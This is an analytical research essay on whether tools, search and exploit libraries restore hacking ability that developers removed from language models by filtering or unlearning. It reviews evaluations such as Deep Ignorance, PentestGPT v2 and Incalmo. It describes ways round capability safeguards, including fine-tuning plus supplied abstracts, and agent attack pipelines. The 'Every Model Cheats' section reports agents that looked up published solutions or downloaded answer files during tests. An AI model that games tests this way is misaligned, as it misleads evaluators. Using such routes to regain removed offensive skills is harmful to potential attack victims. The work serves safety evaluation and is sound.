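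Both builds ran as agents, so Moonshot's figures only show how they performed with tools. Maier's list of what the agent received includes neither a debugger nor an exploit library, so it is unclear how extensive the toolchain was. Without scores for the builds working without tools, the 9.5-point gap between them has two possible explanations. One is substitution, in which filtering removed a lot of skill and the agent recovered most of it by reading source code and learning from failed attempts. The other is that filtering removed little skill in the first place, because ordinary programming ability is most of what an exploit requires.

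The available evidence favours the explanation that little was removed. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on top of K3 and filtered only the later training. This limited what more the model was taught about attacks, but presumably left in the weights whatever K3 had learned from its original data.

K3.1 Pro also improved greatly at work unrelated to security. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents at the command line, against 13% for K3, according to kv.by. Arena, an outside evaluator that ranks models by how real users' sessions go, put K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models after more than 17,500 long agent sessions, IT之家 reports. On Arena's measure of how reliably a model runs commands, relative to the average model, K3.1 Pro scored +7.9%, up from −4.5% for K3. A model that makes fewer mistakes at the command line will also get further with a debugger or an exploit framework.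 Filtering out security data leaves that command-line ability intact, as intended.

A simple test would help separate the explanations. Moonshot has both builds and could give each a set of questions like WMDP-Cyber without any tools. If the filtered build scored much lower on the questions but still came within 10 points of the other as an agent, the natural explanation would be that tools made up for the missing knowledge. If both scored about the same on the questions, there was little missing knowledge for tools to replace.

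Moonshot also published its rivals' scores on its own test and on two others, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. A dash marks a combination with no published figure.

| | xdev-bench-hard | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered build | 90.5 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.7 | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 | 74.7 | 20.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1 | 54.4 | 15.0 |
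| Kimi K3 | 33.3 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 100 | 42.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 91.0 | 34.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 83.0 | 30.4 |

The Indian Express quotes Moonshot as not wanting to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The table is consistent with that aim, since the released model trails the three American models on both outside tests and trails DeepSeek's model by what looks like a single task on Moonshot's own test. But Moonshot has not published that test, so nobody outside the company can check the comparison that matters most here. Maier adds that the rivals' scores throughout the launch post come from public leaderboards, other companies' documents and Moonshot's own runs.

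ExploitGym would have been a better benchmark than ExploitBench for comparing the two builds. GPT-6 Astra has already reached 100 on ExploitBench, while the best score on ExploitGym is 42.4, so a difference in skill would be easier to see there. Moonshot gave no ExploitGym score for the unfiltered build.

Moonshot had promised the weights by 4 November 2026, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) and IT之家 both reported the release on 5 November, Beijing time. Moonshot AI's download page, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. IT之家 puts the files at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes heavily compressed, which is too large for consumer hardware but not for a rented cluster. Outside researchers can now run the filtered build with and without tools and fill the two "removed" places themselves, but they can't fill the "intact" places because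 the unfiltered build is not public.

No independent test of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability seems to have appeared by early November. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint assessment of the older K3 by the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI, an American government centre that tests AI models. It included ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can develop a complete exploit for a given vulnerability. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives K3's overall score as 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. The same assessment of K3.1 Pro would at least show whether Moonshot's figures for the released model hold up.

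There is even less evidence from Anthropic's attempt with Claude Opus 4.7. When the company released the model in April 2026, it said that it had experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" its cyber abilities, meaning to lower them without affecting its other abilities. The nearest thing to a comparison is with the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, on CyberGym, a benchmark that gives an agent a program's source code and a description of a known flaw, and asks for an input that triggers the flaw. According to press coverage, Opus 4.6 scored 73.8% and Opus 4.7 scored 73.1%. Both figures are secondhand, and a 0.7-point difference is too small to mean anything by itself.

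Another reported score for Opus 4.6 is lower, about 67%. The higher figure probably comes from a rerun in which Anthropic changed the settings of the software around the model to bring out more of its ability. If so, a change in the toolchain added about seven points, roughly ten times the difference between the two models. Comparing the older figure for Opus 4.6 with the new one for Opus 4.7 would then suggest that hacking ability had risen by six points, when it had not risen at all under equal conditions.

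The flat score could mean that Anthropic's intervention worked, since new models usually do better than their predecessors on such tests. It could equally mean that the intervention had no effect and the new model wasn't better at this task. Scores from a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the intervention would distinguish the two, but Anthropic has published none, so the reduced model with tools can only be compared with a different model. CyberGym also doesn't measure exploitation skill, since it only tests whether a model can trigger a vulnerability.

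### Taking the knowledge out of the toolchain

Fu and colleagues varied two things at once in a defensive task. Their agent reads a recording of network traffic and identifies which connections are attacks. Three copies of a language model, GPT-5.5, divide the work. One chooses what to investigate and when to stop, another plans the steps, and a third writes and runs the code. They share 157 tools, from programs that read the recordings to classifiers, which are small models trained on labelled examples to tell attacks from ordinary traffic.

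The agent also has a knowledge base of rules, each linking a kind of attack to measurable features of traffic. The rule for cryptocurrency mining, for instance, matches long connections with small packets and long pauses between packets, with a numerical threshold for each feature. A language model extracted the rules from more than 50 published systems, and people checked them against the original papers. The planner looks up the rules that best match the request and the traffic.

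GPT-5.5 presumably knows in general terms how mining software or a trojan behaves, but it doesn't connect that knowledge to columns of numbers. When Fu and colleagues showed five leading language models 1,000 connections that a banking trojan had made to its operators, no model identified more than three. The knowledge base links the numbers to the behavior.

Fu and colleagues then ran an ablation, removing one component to see how much the result depended on it. They measured the result by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks the agent catches. On web attacks, the complete agent scored 99.95 out of 100. Removing the knowledge base lowered the score by 5.39 points with the classifiers still available and by 68.94 points in what Fu and colleagues call the unsupervised setting.

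They do not define "unsupervised" where they report the result. The word usually means without labelled examples, and the sentence contrasts this setting with one in which classifiers remain, so the agent presumably worked without the trained classifiers. On that reading, the knowledge base stands in for the skill and the classifiers for the tools, and the study tests all four combinations of having or lacking each. Without the knowledge base, the agent scored 94.56 with classifiers and at most 31.06 without them, because removing the knowledge base had lowered a score of at most 100 by 68.94 points. The classifiers therefore added at least 63.5 points for the agent without the knowledge base and at most 31.06 for the agent with it.

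This is substantial substitution, but scores this close to the maximum make it look larger than it is. The complete agent fell 0.05 points short of a perfect score, while the agent without the knowledge base fell 5.44 points short, about a hundred times as far. In a network with millions of connections a day, that difference could determine whether an alarm is useful.

The classifiers also replace the knowledge only on the kind of traffic they were trained on. Fu and colleagues trained competing systems on one collection of traffic and tested them on another that contained the same categories of attack. The best of these systems fell to about 3 points, while the full NetAgent still scored 90.04. They credit the planning and the retrieved attack rules for NetAgent's score. Like a library of finished exploits, a trained classifier replaces knowledge very well for cases its makers anticipated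 and poorly for others.

The result applies only partly to skill removal, because the ablation removed knowledge from the toolchain and left GPT-5.5 itself unchanged. An unlearned model would have lost some of its own knowledge of attacks and might understand the rules less well. The ablation shows that one external source of knowledge can replace another, but not that either can replace what a model has learned.

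In another experiment, Fu and colleagues kept the tools fixed and replaced GPT-5.5 with Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, in one role at a time.

| Role given to the small model | F1 on web attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 99.95 |
| Writing and running code | 99.89 |
| Planning | 91.73 |
| Deciding what to investigate and conclude | 82.41 |
| All three | 77.45 |

The small model wrote code almost as successfully as the large one, because the surrounding software caught its errors and made it try again, but it needed 4.9 times as much code. The tools did much less to make up for weak planning, and least of all for weak judgement about conflicting evidence. Since the small model is weaker at everything, this experiment can't isolate attack skill. But it suggests that tools with good error messages can replace the ability to write correct code more easily than the ability to decide what to do. This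 fits Deng and colleagues' finding that most failures of penetration-testing agents come from poor planning.

The software that connects the tools to the model also greatly changed the scores. Fu and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the same library in a simpler agent loop, and it scored below 50 on three of the nine tasks, typically because it called no more than three tools before concluding. In the full system, replacing the code-based way of combining tools with separate tool calls lowered the score by 26.57 points on web attacks, and replacing the structured memory with plain notes lowered it by 35.57. Both losses are several times the 5.39 points that the knowledge base added when the classifiers were present. A four-score experiment with a poor agent loop could therefore suggest that tools hardly help a model without the skill, and a better loop could reverse that result with the same model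 and tools.

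## What happens when the agent can look up what was removed?

The simplest tool an agent can have is a search engine, which returns only text. Capability removal changes a model's weights, but search results enter through the prompt, and the model reads them with its general reading ability, which developers keep on purpose. A model that has lost the details of a flaw may therefore still read a public description of it, follow any code quoted there, and write a program based on what it read.

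### Forgetting the tiger

Most language models can learn a task from a description in the prompt, with no change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argued in *UnUnlearning* that this ability makes unlearning ineffective for controlling what a model can do.

Their example concerns animals. A model knows that an animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, that a big striped cat is a tiger, and that a big striped animal that gallops is a zebra. The developer then removes the tiger perfectly. "Big" and "striped" have to stay, because the model needs them for the zebra, and the cat stays too. A user can now define a tiger in one sentence, and the model can reason about tigers again. If M is the original model, M̂ the model after unlearning and X̂ the forbidden material, the claim is that for some prompt

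M̂(prompt + X̂) ≈ M(X̂)

In words, with the right text in front of it, the unlearned model answers questions about the forbidden material much as the original did.

Even a perfect unlearning method, which would produce a model just like one that had never trained on the data, couldn't stop that model from learning what a tiger is from the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They doubt that such filters can catch everything, because the same passage can be harmless in one context and harmful in another.

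The paper contains no experiments, and the tiger example is an easy case because one sentence connects ideas the model already has. The more background knowledge is removed, the more text a user must supply. A model that knows C and how programs use memory might need only a paragraph about a new flaw. A model without that knowledge would need something closer to a textbook, but it would also be a poor programmer. Shumailov and colleagues concede that models can't solve every task perfectly from a description alone.

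### Biology without the papers

The closest thing to an experimental test comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on data from which they had filtered text related to biological weapons. Each model was small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and trained on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens contained more instructions and specialist material than the rest.

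The filter has two stages. The first checks each training document against a list of technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. A language model compiled this list from the hazardous biology papers that accompany the WMDP benchmark. Documents with two or more of the terms go to a small classifier, which decides whether to remove them. More than 90% of documents never reach the classifier, so filtering adds less than 1% to the computation used in training. A stronger version skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more listed terms. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in the final phase.

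A model can score 46% on WMDP's biology questions by always picking the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues used two stricter tests. One kept only the questions that three other models had failed to answer from the options alone. The other never showed the model the options side by side, and measured which answer the model assigned the highest probability. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

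| | No filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, multiple choice | 42.97 | 35.37 |
| Biology, answers scored separately | 36.34 | 24.44 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.05 | 55.53 |

On the second test the filtered model scored no better than guessing, which gives 25%, but on the first it kept more than half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Test-taking tricks may explain some of this, since a model can still compare the options on the first test. The general scores hardly changed. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of hazardous papers, over ten times more than earlier safeguards had withstood.

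O'Brien and colleagues then tested whether the filtered models could use the missing knowledge when given it. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts of the hazardous papers. An expert was meant to know each answer from memory, while a layperson was meant to find the question hard alone but trivial with the abstract. The model saw only the question in the "closed-book" version and also saw the abstract in the "open-book" version. Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well on the open-book version.

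O'Brien and colleagues treat this as a stand-in for a search tool, but no model ran a search; the prompt already contained the abstract with the answer. The test therefore measures reading, not the ability to find the right abstract or notice when a source is wrong. They had asked for questions that anyone could answer with the abstract, so it would have been surprising if the filtered models had failed.

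Circuit breaking, a second safeguard related to RMU, trains a finished model so that its activations for hazardous text no longer resemble the original ones. Filtered models with circuit breaking often could not answer the questions even when given the abstract, which supports the suspicion that a model treated with RMU would have trouble using material meant to help it. However, when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on hazardous papers and then supplied the abstracts, none of the safeguards held, alone or combined. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it and supply abstracts in the same way.

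For a hosted model, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider could remove sensitive knowledge from the weights, keep it in a separate database, and let only trusted users' sessions consult it. They point out in a footnote that if a harmful answer is easy to find by searching, a person could find it without the model. That objection is good when the answer is a fact in a paper's abstract, but weaker for hacking, where it is easy to find a description of a flaw and hard to use the flaw to gain access. An agent may be able to do the hard part too.

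### Why hacking may differ

The biology questions only required the model to read an abstract and pick an option. A break-in takes many steps, and the public description of a flaw typically names the faulty component and the kind of mistake, so the attacker has to work out the rest. A model that reads an abstract correctly could easily fail at this. In the version of the paper that appeared at a 2026 conference, O'Brien and colleagues list the small models, the lack of instruction training and the reliance on multiple-choice biology questions as limitations.

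Other differences make lookup more useful to a hacker than to a biologist. An agent can run what it has just read about and immediately see whether it worked, whereas a biology protocol needs a laboratory. Larger models should also benefit more from the same page, because they read and program better.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of the training documents, but fails for general tendencies such as toxic language. Facts about a particular virus are precise and rare, but exploitation skill is only partly so. The details of a particular attack are rare, while the general understanding of how programs fail is not, as Lang and colleagues' objection to filtering implies. A filter would then mostly remove the details, which an agent can easily find with a search engine, and leave the understanding, which is much harder to look up.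 If that is right, lookup could restore more capability in hacking than in biology, because filtering would have removed less of what matters.

### Known flaws with and without a description

In an early experiment, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) measured how much a public description of a vulnerability helps an agent exploit it. For *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, they collected 15 known vulnerabilities in open-source programs, mostly web applications, and set up copies to attack. Their 91-line agent gave GPT-4 a browser, a terminal, a code interpreter and web search. It exploited 13 of the 15 vulnerabilities when given their CVE descriptions, but only one without them.

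Both figures count a flaw as exploited if any of five attempts succeeded. With the description, a single attempt succeeded 40% of the time.

The description helped the agent exploit the flaw as well as find it. Without it, GPT-4 identified the right vulnerability in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five. It averaged 21 actions without the description and 24 with it, a similarity that Fang and colleagues attribute partly to the limited amount of text GPT-4 could hold at once. An agent that has to search for the flaw therefore has fewer actions left for exploiting it.

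Eleven of the 15 flaws were published after GPT-4's training data ended, so GPT-4 could not have learned about them in training. In this narrow sense, it resembled a model with perfectly filtered data. With the descriptions, it exploited nine of the 11, so lookup made up for the missing facts very well. But GPT-4 still had its general exploitation skill, so the study provides only the "intact" scores in the four-score experiment and can't show how much a description would help a model that had lost the skill.

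GPT-4 exploited 13 flaws when given their descriptions, while GPT-3.5 and eight open models exploited none with the same descriptions and tools. One of the open models was a version of Mixtral-8x7B, which had scored nearly as high as GPT-4 on WMDP-Cyber. Fang and colleagues thought the weaker models were much worse at using tools. The comparison between GPT-4 and Mixtral is crude because the two differ in many ways, but it suggests that a description is of little use to a model that can't act on it. Current open-weight models are far better at acting on one than Mixtral was.

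The study attracted a lot of criticism. Rohlf (2024) rejected its conclusions in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* and noted that the data set was small and consisted mostly of common types of flaw in web software. Shanchieh Yang, research director at the Rochester Institute of Technology's Global Cybersecurity Institute, told IBM (Gregory, 2024) that the 87% might be an overstatement. The sample alone justifies caution, because 13 successes out of 15 are compatible with a true rate from about 60% to 96%.

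Fang and colleagues left out flaws they couldn't reproduce, in some cases because the CVE description was too vague. The remaining 15 therefore had better descriptions than usual, which favours the agent. The agent also had web search, and the public version of the paper omits its prompt, so readers can't tell how often GPT-4 worked out an exploit from the description and how often it found one online. The difference wouldn't matter to an attacker, but it does matter for judging how much skill the model contributed.

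In newer tests with models of that generation, a description of the flaw helped less. *CVE-Bench* (2025) ran three agent programs, by default with GPT-4o, against real vulnerabilities in web applications. The agents exploited up to 25% of the vulnerabilities with a description and up to 13% without one. The description roughly doubled their success, whereas Fang and colleagues had found a twelvefold increase.

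GPT-6 Astra's score of 100 on ExploitBench suggests that neither study describes what agents can do now. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) presents a team of agents that starts with a published CVE entry and tries to produce an exploit that demonstrably works. A leading model with its exploitation skill intact may often need no help beyond a published description of the vulnerability. How far this holds for a model without that skill is unknown.

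### When agents search for the answer

Agents also look things up when nobody has given them a description. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 22 models did this on 23 medium-difficulty tasks from Cybench, the set of capture-the-flag problems described earlier. The models had a command line and web search, and contestants have published solutions to many of the tasks.

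With no instruction about cheating, the models passed 210 of 506 attempts (41.5%). Kouremetis and colleagues then checked the record of every attempt for cheating, using another language model, a program that searched for suspicious patterns, and a human reviewer for disputed cases. They found signs of it in 78 of the passes. Counting those as failures lowers the pass rate to 26.1%.

At least 92% of this 15.4-point gap involved lookup. Of the 167 attempts with signs of cheating, successful or not, 161 included a web search for the task or its solution. In the other six, the agent only probed the test system, for instance by looking for a file that contained the answer. Even if all six passed, the other 72 of the 78 suspicious passes included a search.

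The models didn't necessarily need the lookup. The auditors counted a search for a published solution as cheating even if it returned nothing useful. When Kouremetis and colleagues repeated the test with an instruction not to search for solutions, clean passes rose to 36.0%, or 34.4% with a sterner warning. Claude Opus 4.8 had passed 19 tasks with no instruction, 11 of them with signs of cheating. Told not to cheat, it passed 20, all cleanly, so it mostly didn't need the search. Compared with the rates under instruction, models needed lookup for roughly 5 to 7 of the 15 points. This estimate is uncertain because each model attempted each task only once per condition and results varied a good deal between runs.

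On some tasks, lookup was practically the only way to pass. In the first condition, the models passed three cryptography problems 20 times, all with signs of cheating. In the two conditions with instructions, they managed one clean pass in total on the same problems. Published solutions to these problems substituted for a skill that nearly all the models lacked, though no developer had deliberately removed it.

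Two recorded attempts show different kinds of lookup. Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent more than 200 messages trying to get past a web server's access rules, then searched for the task by name, found a contestant's account of the missing trick, and adapted it. Claude Opus 4.8 studied a different program for about 40 messages, then downloaded the organisers' official solution, which contained the secret string. The first resembles a real attack, in which an agent that finds a method online still has to carry it out. The second has no equivalent outside a competition, since a real server's secrets are not normally published. Kouremetis and colleagues do not separate the two, so their figures don't measure how much lookup would help against a real target.

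The audit also understates lookup because it allowed searches for general techniques and software documentation, so some of the "clean" passes probably relied on looked-up knowledge. Allowing these searches is reasonable in a study of cheating, but for an agent with its hacking knowledge removed, a page that explains a general technique may be the most useful thing it can find.

### What a search cannot return

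An agent can only look up what someone has written down, and much of what it needs during an attack exists only on the target. In *Construction and Evaluation of LLM-based agents for Semi-Autonomous penetration testing* (Kobayashi, Fuchi and colleagues, 2025), an agent based mainly on GPT-4o attacked a practice machine with access to web search and a library of security references, while a person approved its commands. When it had trouble running a published exploit, it searched for the instructions and corrected its mistakes. After getting in, it struggled to find the right files and directories, because no outside source describes how a particular machine is organised. The evaluation was informal and covered one machine rated easy, but any agent that relies on published material would face the same difficulty.

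Published material is also often incomplete. Fang and colleagues observe that many vulnerability disclosures give no step-by-step instructions, so the attacker has to reconstruct the steps. A skilled model can do this from what it knows about similar flaws, but a model without exploitation skill would need a more detailed source, which may not exist for an obscure program.

An agent's search results would also include wrong entries, such as the hundreds of fake PHP exploits that Google's analysts described. An agent that understands exploitation can reject many of them by reading the code. One that doesn't has to try them, and it learns little from a failure, because the exploit may be fake, the target may be running another version, or the agent may have chosen the wrong settings. Outdated entries cause the same confusion when an administrator has already fixed the flaw.

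Lookup helps least with flaws that nobody has published. A search engine can still explain the general type of flaw, but the agent has to find the particular one itself. According to the abstract of a later paper on teams of agents, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*, agents that could exploit a described flaw still performed poorly on flaws they didn't know about beforehand, although teams of agents did better. *ZeroDayBench* tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 on finding and repairing 22 new critical vulnerabilities in open-source programs, and found that they could not yet solve its tasks on their own. Stronger models have since replaced all three, and repairing a flaw is different from exploiting it, so the result doesn't show what current agents can do.

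## How much do ready-made exploits and better tool interfaces add?

For many published flaws, an agent can use a finished exploit from a framework such as Metasploit instead of building one from a description. Developers can also place software between the model and its tools to check commands, tidy up their output or carry out whole stages of an attack.

### Choosing and setting up a finished exploit

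In *AUTOPENBENCH*, Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues (2024) gave an agent running GPT-4o a computer with standard security tools and had it attack 33 vulnerable systems. Twenty-two were exercises typical of security courses. The other 11 reproduced real flaws published between 2014 and 2024, and the team chose only flaws for which Metasploit has an exploit, so the agent never had to write its own for these.

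On its own, the agent solved one of the 11 tasks. A second version, in which a person gave the agent one subtask at a time, read its report and chose the next subtask, solved eight. The table shows how many of the 11 tasks got through each stage. The counts are the whole numbers that fit the published percentages.

| Stage | Agent alone | Agent with a person's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the target machine | 11 | 11 |
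| Identifies the vulnerable program | 6 | 11 |
| Picks the right exploit | 5 | 11 |
| Sets it up correctly | 3 | 9 |
| Retrieves the secret string | 1 | 8 |

Gioacchini and colleagues report that the agent picked the right exploit in five of six tasks (83%) and set it up wrongly in two of those five (40%). So even with a finished exploit available, the agent got it to work in only half of the cases where it had identified the vulnerable program. These samples are small, and three correct set-ups out of five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 15% to 95%.

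The most common failure happened before the exploit library could help. In five of the 11 tasks, the agent relied on the scanner's label for a service and didn't examine the target closely enough to identify the application running there. The person who guided the second version fixed all five failures without writing an exploit, by splitting up the goal and pointing out mistakes.

The guided agent also did better on the real flaws (8 of 11) than on the student exercises (13 of 22), though the exercises were meant to be easier. It had twice as many steps for the real flaws, which may explain some of the difference, and the ready-made exploits probably helped too. Metasploit is no use for the four cryptography exercises, and even with guidance the agent solved only one of them.

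Current agents make far fewer mistakes at the command line than GPT-4o, an older model, so set-up errors are probably rarer now. An agent can also often correct a wrong setting and try again. Even the old 50% would be a large gain for a model that can't write exploits at all.

### Which failures better tools repair

Deng and colleagues used three tests to find out why penetration-testing agents fail. The first, XBOW, is a set of 104 web security tasks, most of which take one to three steps. The second has 13 practice machines that the agent must take over completely. The third, GOAD, is a simulated company network of five Windows machines, where a successful attack links five to ten steps.

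The 200 failed runs mentioned earlier came from these tests, 40 from each of five agents. Two researchers read them and recorded a capability gap when the agent named the right attack but lacked the program or got the command wrong. They recorded a planning failure when the agent had already used its tools successfully in the same run but still failed. Missing tools and wrong syntax accounted for 26% of the failures, and misread output or missing knowledge for another 16%. In the planning failures, agents forgot earlier findings (18% of all failures), committed too early to one path (16%), kept exploring without attacking (12%) or failed to connect the stages of an attack (12%).

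Deng and colleagues conclude that better tooling resolves 68% of the failures on the short web tasks, while 79% of those on GOAD persist regardless of tooling. The effect they measured directly on the web tasks was smaller. Adding the missing tool documentation to PentestGPT, an earlier system of Deng's, raised its success rate from 27% to 38%, which eliminated 15% of its failures (11 of every 73). One reason may be that an agent that gets past a wrong command soon meets another obstacle.

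They then built a new system, PentestGPT v2, and added its parts one at a time to a plain agent running GPT-5.2. The tool layer covers 38 security tools. It checks each command before running it, converts the output to a standard format, tries an alternative when a tool fails, and looks up documentation and known exploits. The planning component scores each line of attack by how many steps seem to remain, how good the evidence is, how often attempts have failed and how full the model's working memory is. When the score is bad, it sends the agent back to gathering information, and it drops lines of attack that keep scoring badly. The memory component keeps hosts, passwords and open connections in a database outside the model.

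| Configuration | Web tasks solved (%) | Practice machines taken over (of 13) | GOAD hosts taken over (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent with a command line | 54 | 8 | 2 |
| + tool layer | 68 | 9 | 2 |
| + planning | 77 | 11 | 3 |
| + memory | 85 | 12 | 4 |

The tool layer fixed 14 of every 46 failures on the web tasks, again well short of two thirds. Planning and memory together added slightly more. On GOAD the tool layer added nothing, although a test with five hosts is too coarse to show a small benefit. Deng and colleagues always added the parts in the same order, so the table can't show how much planning would help an agent with poor tools.

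The planning and memory components are part of the toolchain, so the toolchain as a whole doubled the number of GOAD hosts from two to four. The claim that "planning failures persist regardless of tooling" therefore holds only if "tooling" means just programs and their documentation.

Missing knowledge and bad planning are also hard to tell apart in a log. One of the 13 practice machines, Falafel, has a login page with a subtle fault. PentestGPT extracted the scrambled passwords and tried 47 times to crack them. PentestGPT v2 gave up on cracking after repeated failures, and its knowledge base then returned a page about a PHP quirk that let it past the login. Deng and colleagues present this as better planning. But the older agent may have persisted because it never thought of the quirk, and the newer one needed the page as well as the change of direction. A model that had lost its hacking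 knowledge would often fail in the same way, pursuing the one approach it could think of, and a reader of the log would record a planning failure.

PentestGPT v2, running Claude Opus 4.1, also entered a live competition from May to August 2025, on machines that had no published solutions yet. It took control of 10 of the 13 machines, including all eight rated easy or medium, but neither of the two in the hardest class. Its failures here and on the practice machines came mostly where the knowledge base held nothing relevant. For example, it gave up on a practice machine with a custom network protocol after three failed attempts, because the protocol had no documentation.

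### The same toolchains with stronger models

Before building their own system, Deng and colleagues compared the five existing agents using older and newer models. With GPT-4o, the agents solved 27% to 39% of the web tasks, depending on the toolchain, and with GPT-5 they solved 40% to 49%. The team concluded that toolchains matter less as models improve, because much of their design makes up for temporary weaknesses in the models, such as a short memory or a poor command of security tools.

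The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The gap between the best and worst toolchain shrank from 12 points to 9. Deng and colleagues describe this as a fall of over half because they divide the gap by the lowest score, which rose. They also report that the number of practice machines taken over, out of 13, narrowed from a range of 4–6 to 7–8. But this omits Cochise, an agent with ready-made attacks on Active Directory, the system that manages users and machines in Windows networks. Cochise took over four machines with either model, so the full range with GPT-5 was 4–8, wider than before.

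The gap also stopped narrowing with GPT-5. Deng and colleagues later ran four of the five agents with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each with and without extended reasoning, and the gap on the web tasks was 8 to 11 points every time. When all of them used extended reasoning, PentestGPT v2 beat the best of the four by 24 to 31 points. In the earlier comparison, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 had raised PentestGPT's score by 15 points. The old toolchains had become somewhat more alike, but a better design still made a larger difference than a new generation of models.

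All of these models had their skills intact. Deng and colleagues partly attribute the convergence to recent models already knowing the common exploitation techniques and security tools, so that documentation and exploit databases add little. Capability removal takes away this knowledge. For a model without it, the documentation would become useful again, and the differences between good and bad toolchains would probably widen.

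### Handing whole stages to software

Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) went further in *Incalmo* and took the individual commands away from the model. Their program, also called Incalmo, gives the model five actions: scan a network, move to another machine, raise permissions, look for information, and send data out. The model writes a short script that calls these actions, and ordinary software carries them out. To move to another machine, for instance, the software checks which known flaws the target has, finds a matching exploit in its own library or in Metasploit's, and launches it. The model doesn't need to write or read the exploit. Incalmo also records everything the attack has discovered and suggests possible routes to a target.

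Singer and colleagues tested Incalmo on 40 simulated, undefended company networks of 22 to 50 hosts, which contained known flaws and common mistakes such as unencrypted passwords. Each system had five runs of 75 minutes per network, and a network counted as a success if any run captured at least one important file or host. With Incalmo, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 of the 40. The best of the existing systems, which gave the same model a plain command line and instructions written with an expert, succeeded on three.

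This is a lenient measure, but Incalmo also did better on stricter ones. It succeeded in all five runs on 28 networks, while the command-line system did so on none. However, Incalmo captured every important asset on only nine networks. In some runs the model captured a single asset and stopped, although the software could have shown it further routes.

In logs from ten of the networks, 47% to 90% of the command-line agent's commands were irrelevant to the attack, and it got 6% to 41% of the relevant tasks wrong, depending on the model and the network. In one run, Sonnet 4 tried to write its own exploit for a well-known flaw in Apache Struts, a framework for building web applications. The exploit failed, even though the model's exploitation skill had not been removed. Incalmo avoided this problem by fetching an already tested exploit.

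Singer and colleagues then changed one part of Incalmo at a time. In one variant, they replaced the five actions with 19 smaller ones, some of which launched particular finished exploits. The model could still consult the record of the network and the suggested routes. None of ten models succeeded on any of the ten networks with this variant, so finished exploits were not enough by themselves. However, the variant limited the model to those 19 actions. The command-line agent, which could run anything, at least partly succeeded on two of these networks, so the score of zero probably understates what finished exploits can do in a more flexible set-up.

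Performance fell less when the model lost access to the record and the suggested routes but kept the five actions. Depending on the model, the agent succeeded on one to five fewer networks.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.5 carried out actions in place of the fixed software, with at most ten turns per action. When it replaced the software for all five actions, the attack failed on all three networks tested. When it replaced the software only for moving to another machine, the attack succeeded on all three. The model could apparently handle that stage of an attack, including the exploits, as long as dependable software did everything else.

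With the full version of Incalmo, each of the ten models, including small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 3.5, succeeded on six to nine of the ten networks. On a copy of the network that attackers broke into at the credit agency Equifax in 2017, Haiku 3.5 with Incalmo took the contents of every database, while the much stronger Sonnet 4 with a command line got one file.

Incalmo did so well partly because its library suited the test. Anthropic, which employs one of Incalmo's researchers, acknowledged that the team had built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind and that an attacker would need new ones for real networks. The toolchain had a working exploit for nearly every flaw that mattered, and the 37 successes don't measure how often a real attacker would have the same advantage.

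The tool layer in Deng and colleagues' PentestGPT v2 added nothing on a network of five hosts, while Incalmo made a large difference on networks of up to 50. The networks and models differ, but so do the tools' functions. PentestGPT v2's tool layer mostly makes individual programs easier to use and leaves the model to connect them. Incalmo carries out a whole stage at a time and keeps track of which machines it controls and how to reach them, work that Deng and colleagues classify as planning and memory. On a long attack, a better interface helps most when it also reduces the number of decisions the model has to make.

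Stronger models have since become less dependent on such software. In a later Anthropic test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on a minority of the networks with only standard open-source tools. According to the passage quoted in botwerks' *claude's getting better at evil* (2026), the model immediately recognised a published flaw and wrote a working exploit on its first attempt, without looking anything up. A developer would try to remove this skill, and a model without it would presumably need the toolkit again.

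### Long attacks

Deng and colleagues expect some difficulties, including planning across ten or more exploitation steps, to remain however strong models become. If they are right, a model with a good exploit library but no special planning software would be unable to carry out a long attack, whether or not a developer had removed its hacking skill.

*Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, 2026), a study done for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, provides some support. It examined agents that had already entered a simulated Windows network and had to move through it to reach protected files. The agents had no exploit library or fixed list of tools and wrote their own commands. In one mode, a human expert supplied an ordered list of subtasks. In another, the model wrote the list itself. In the third, it received only the goal and had to find out everything else.

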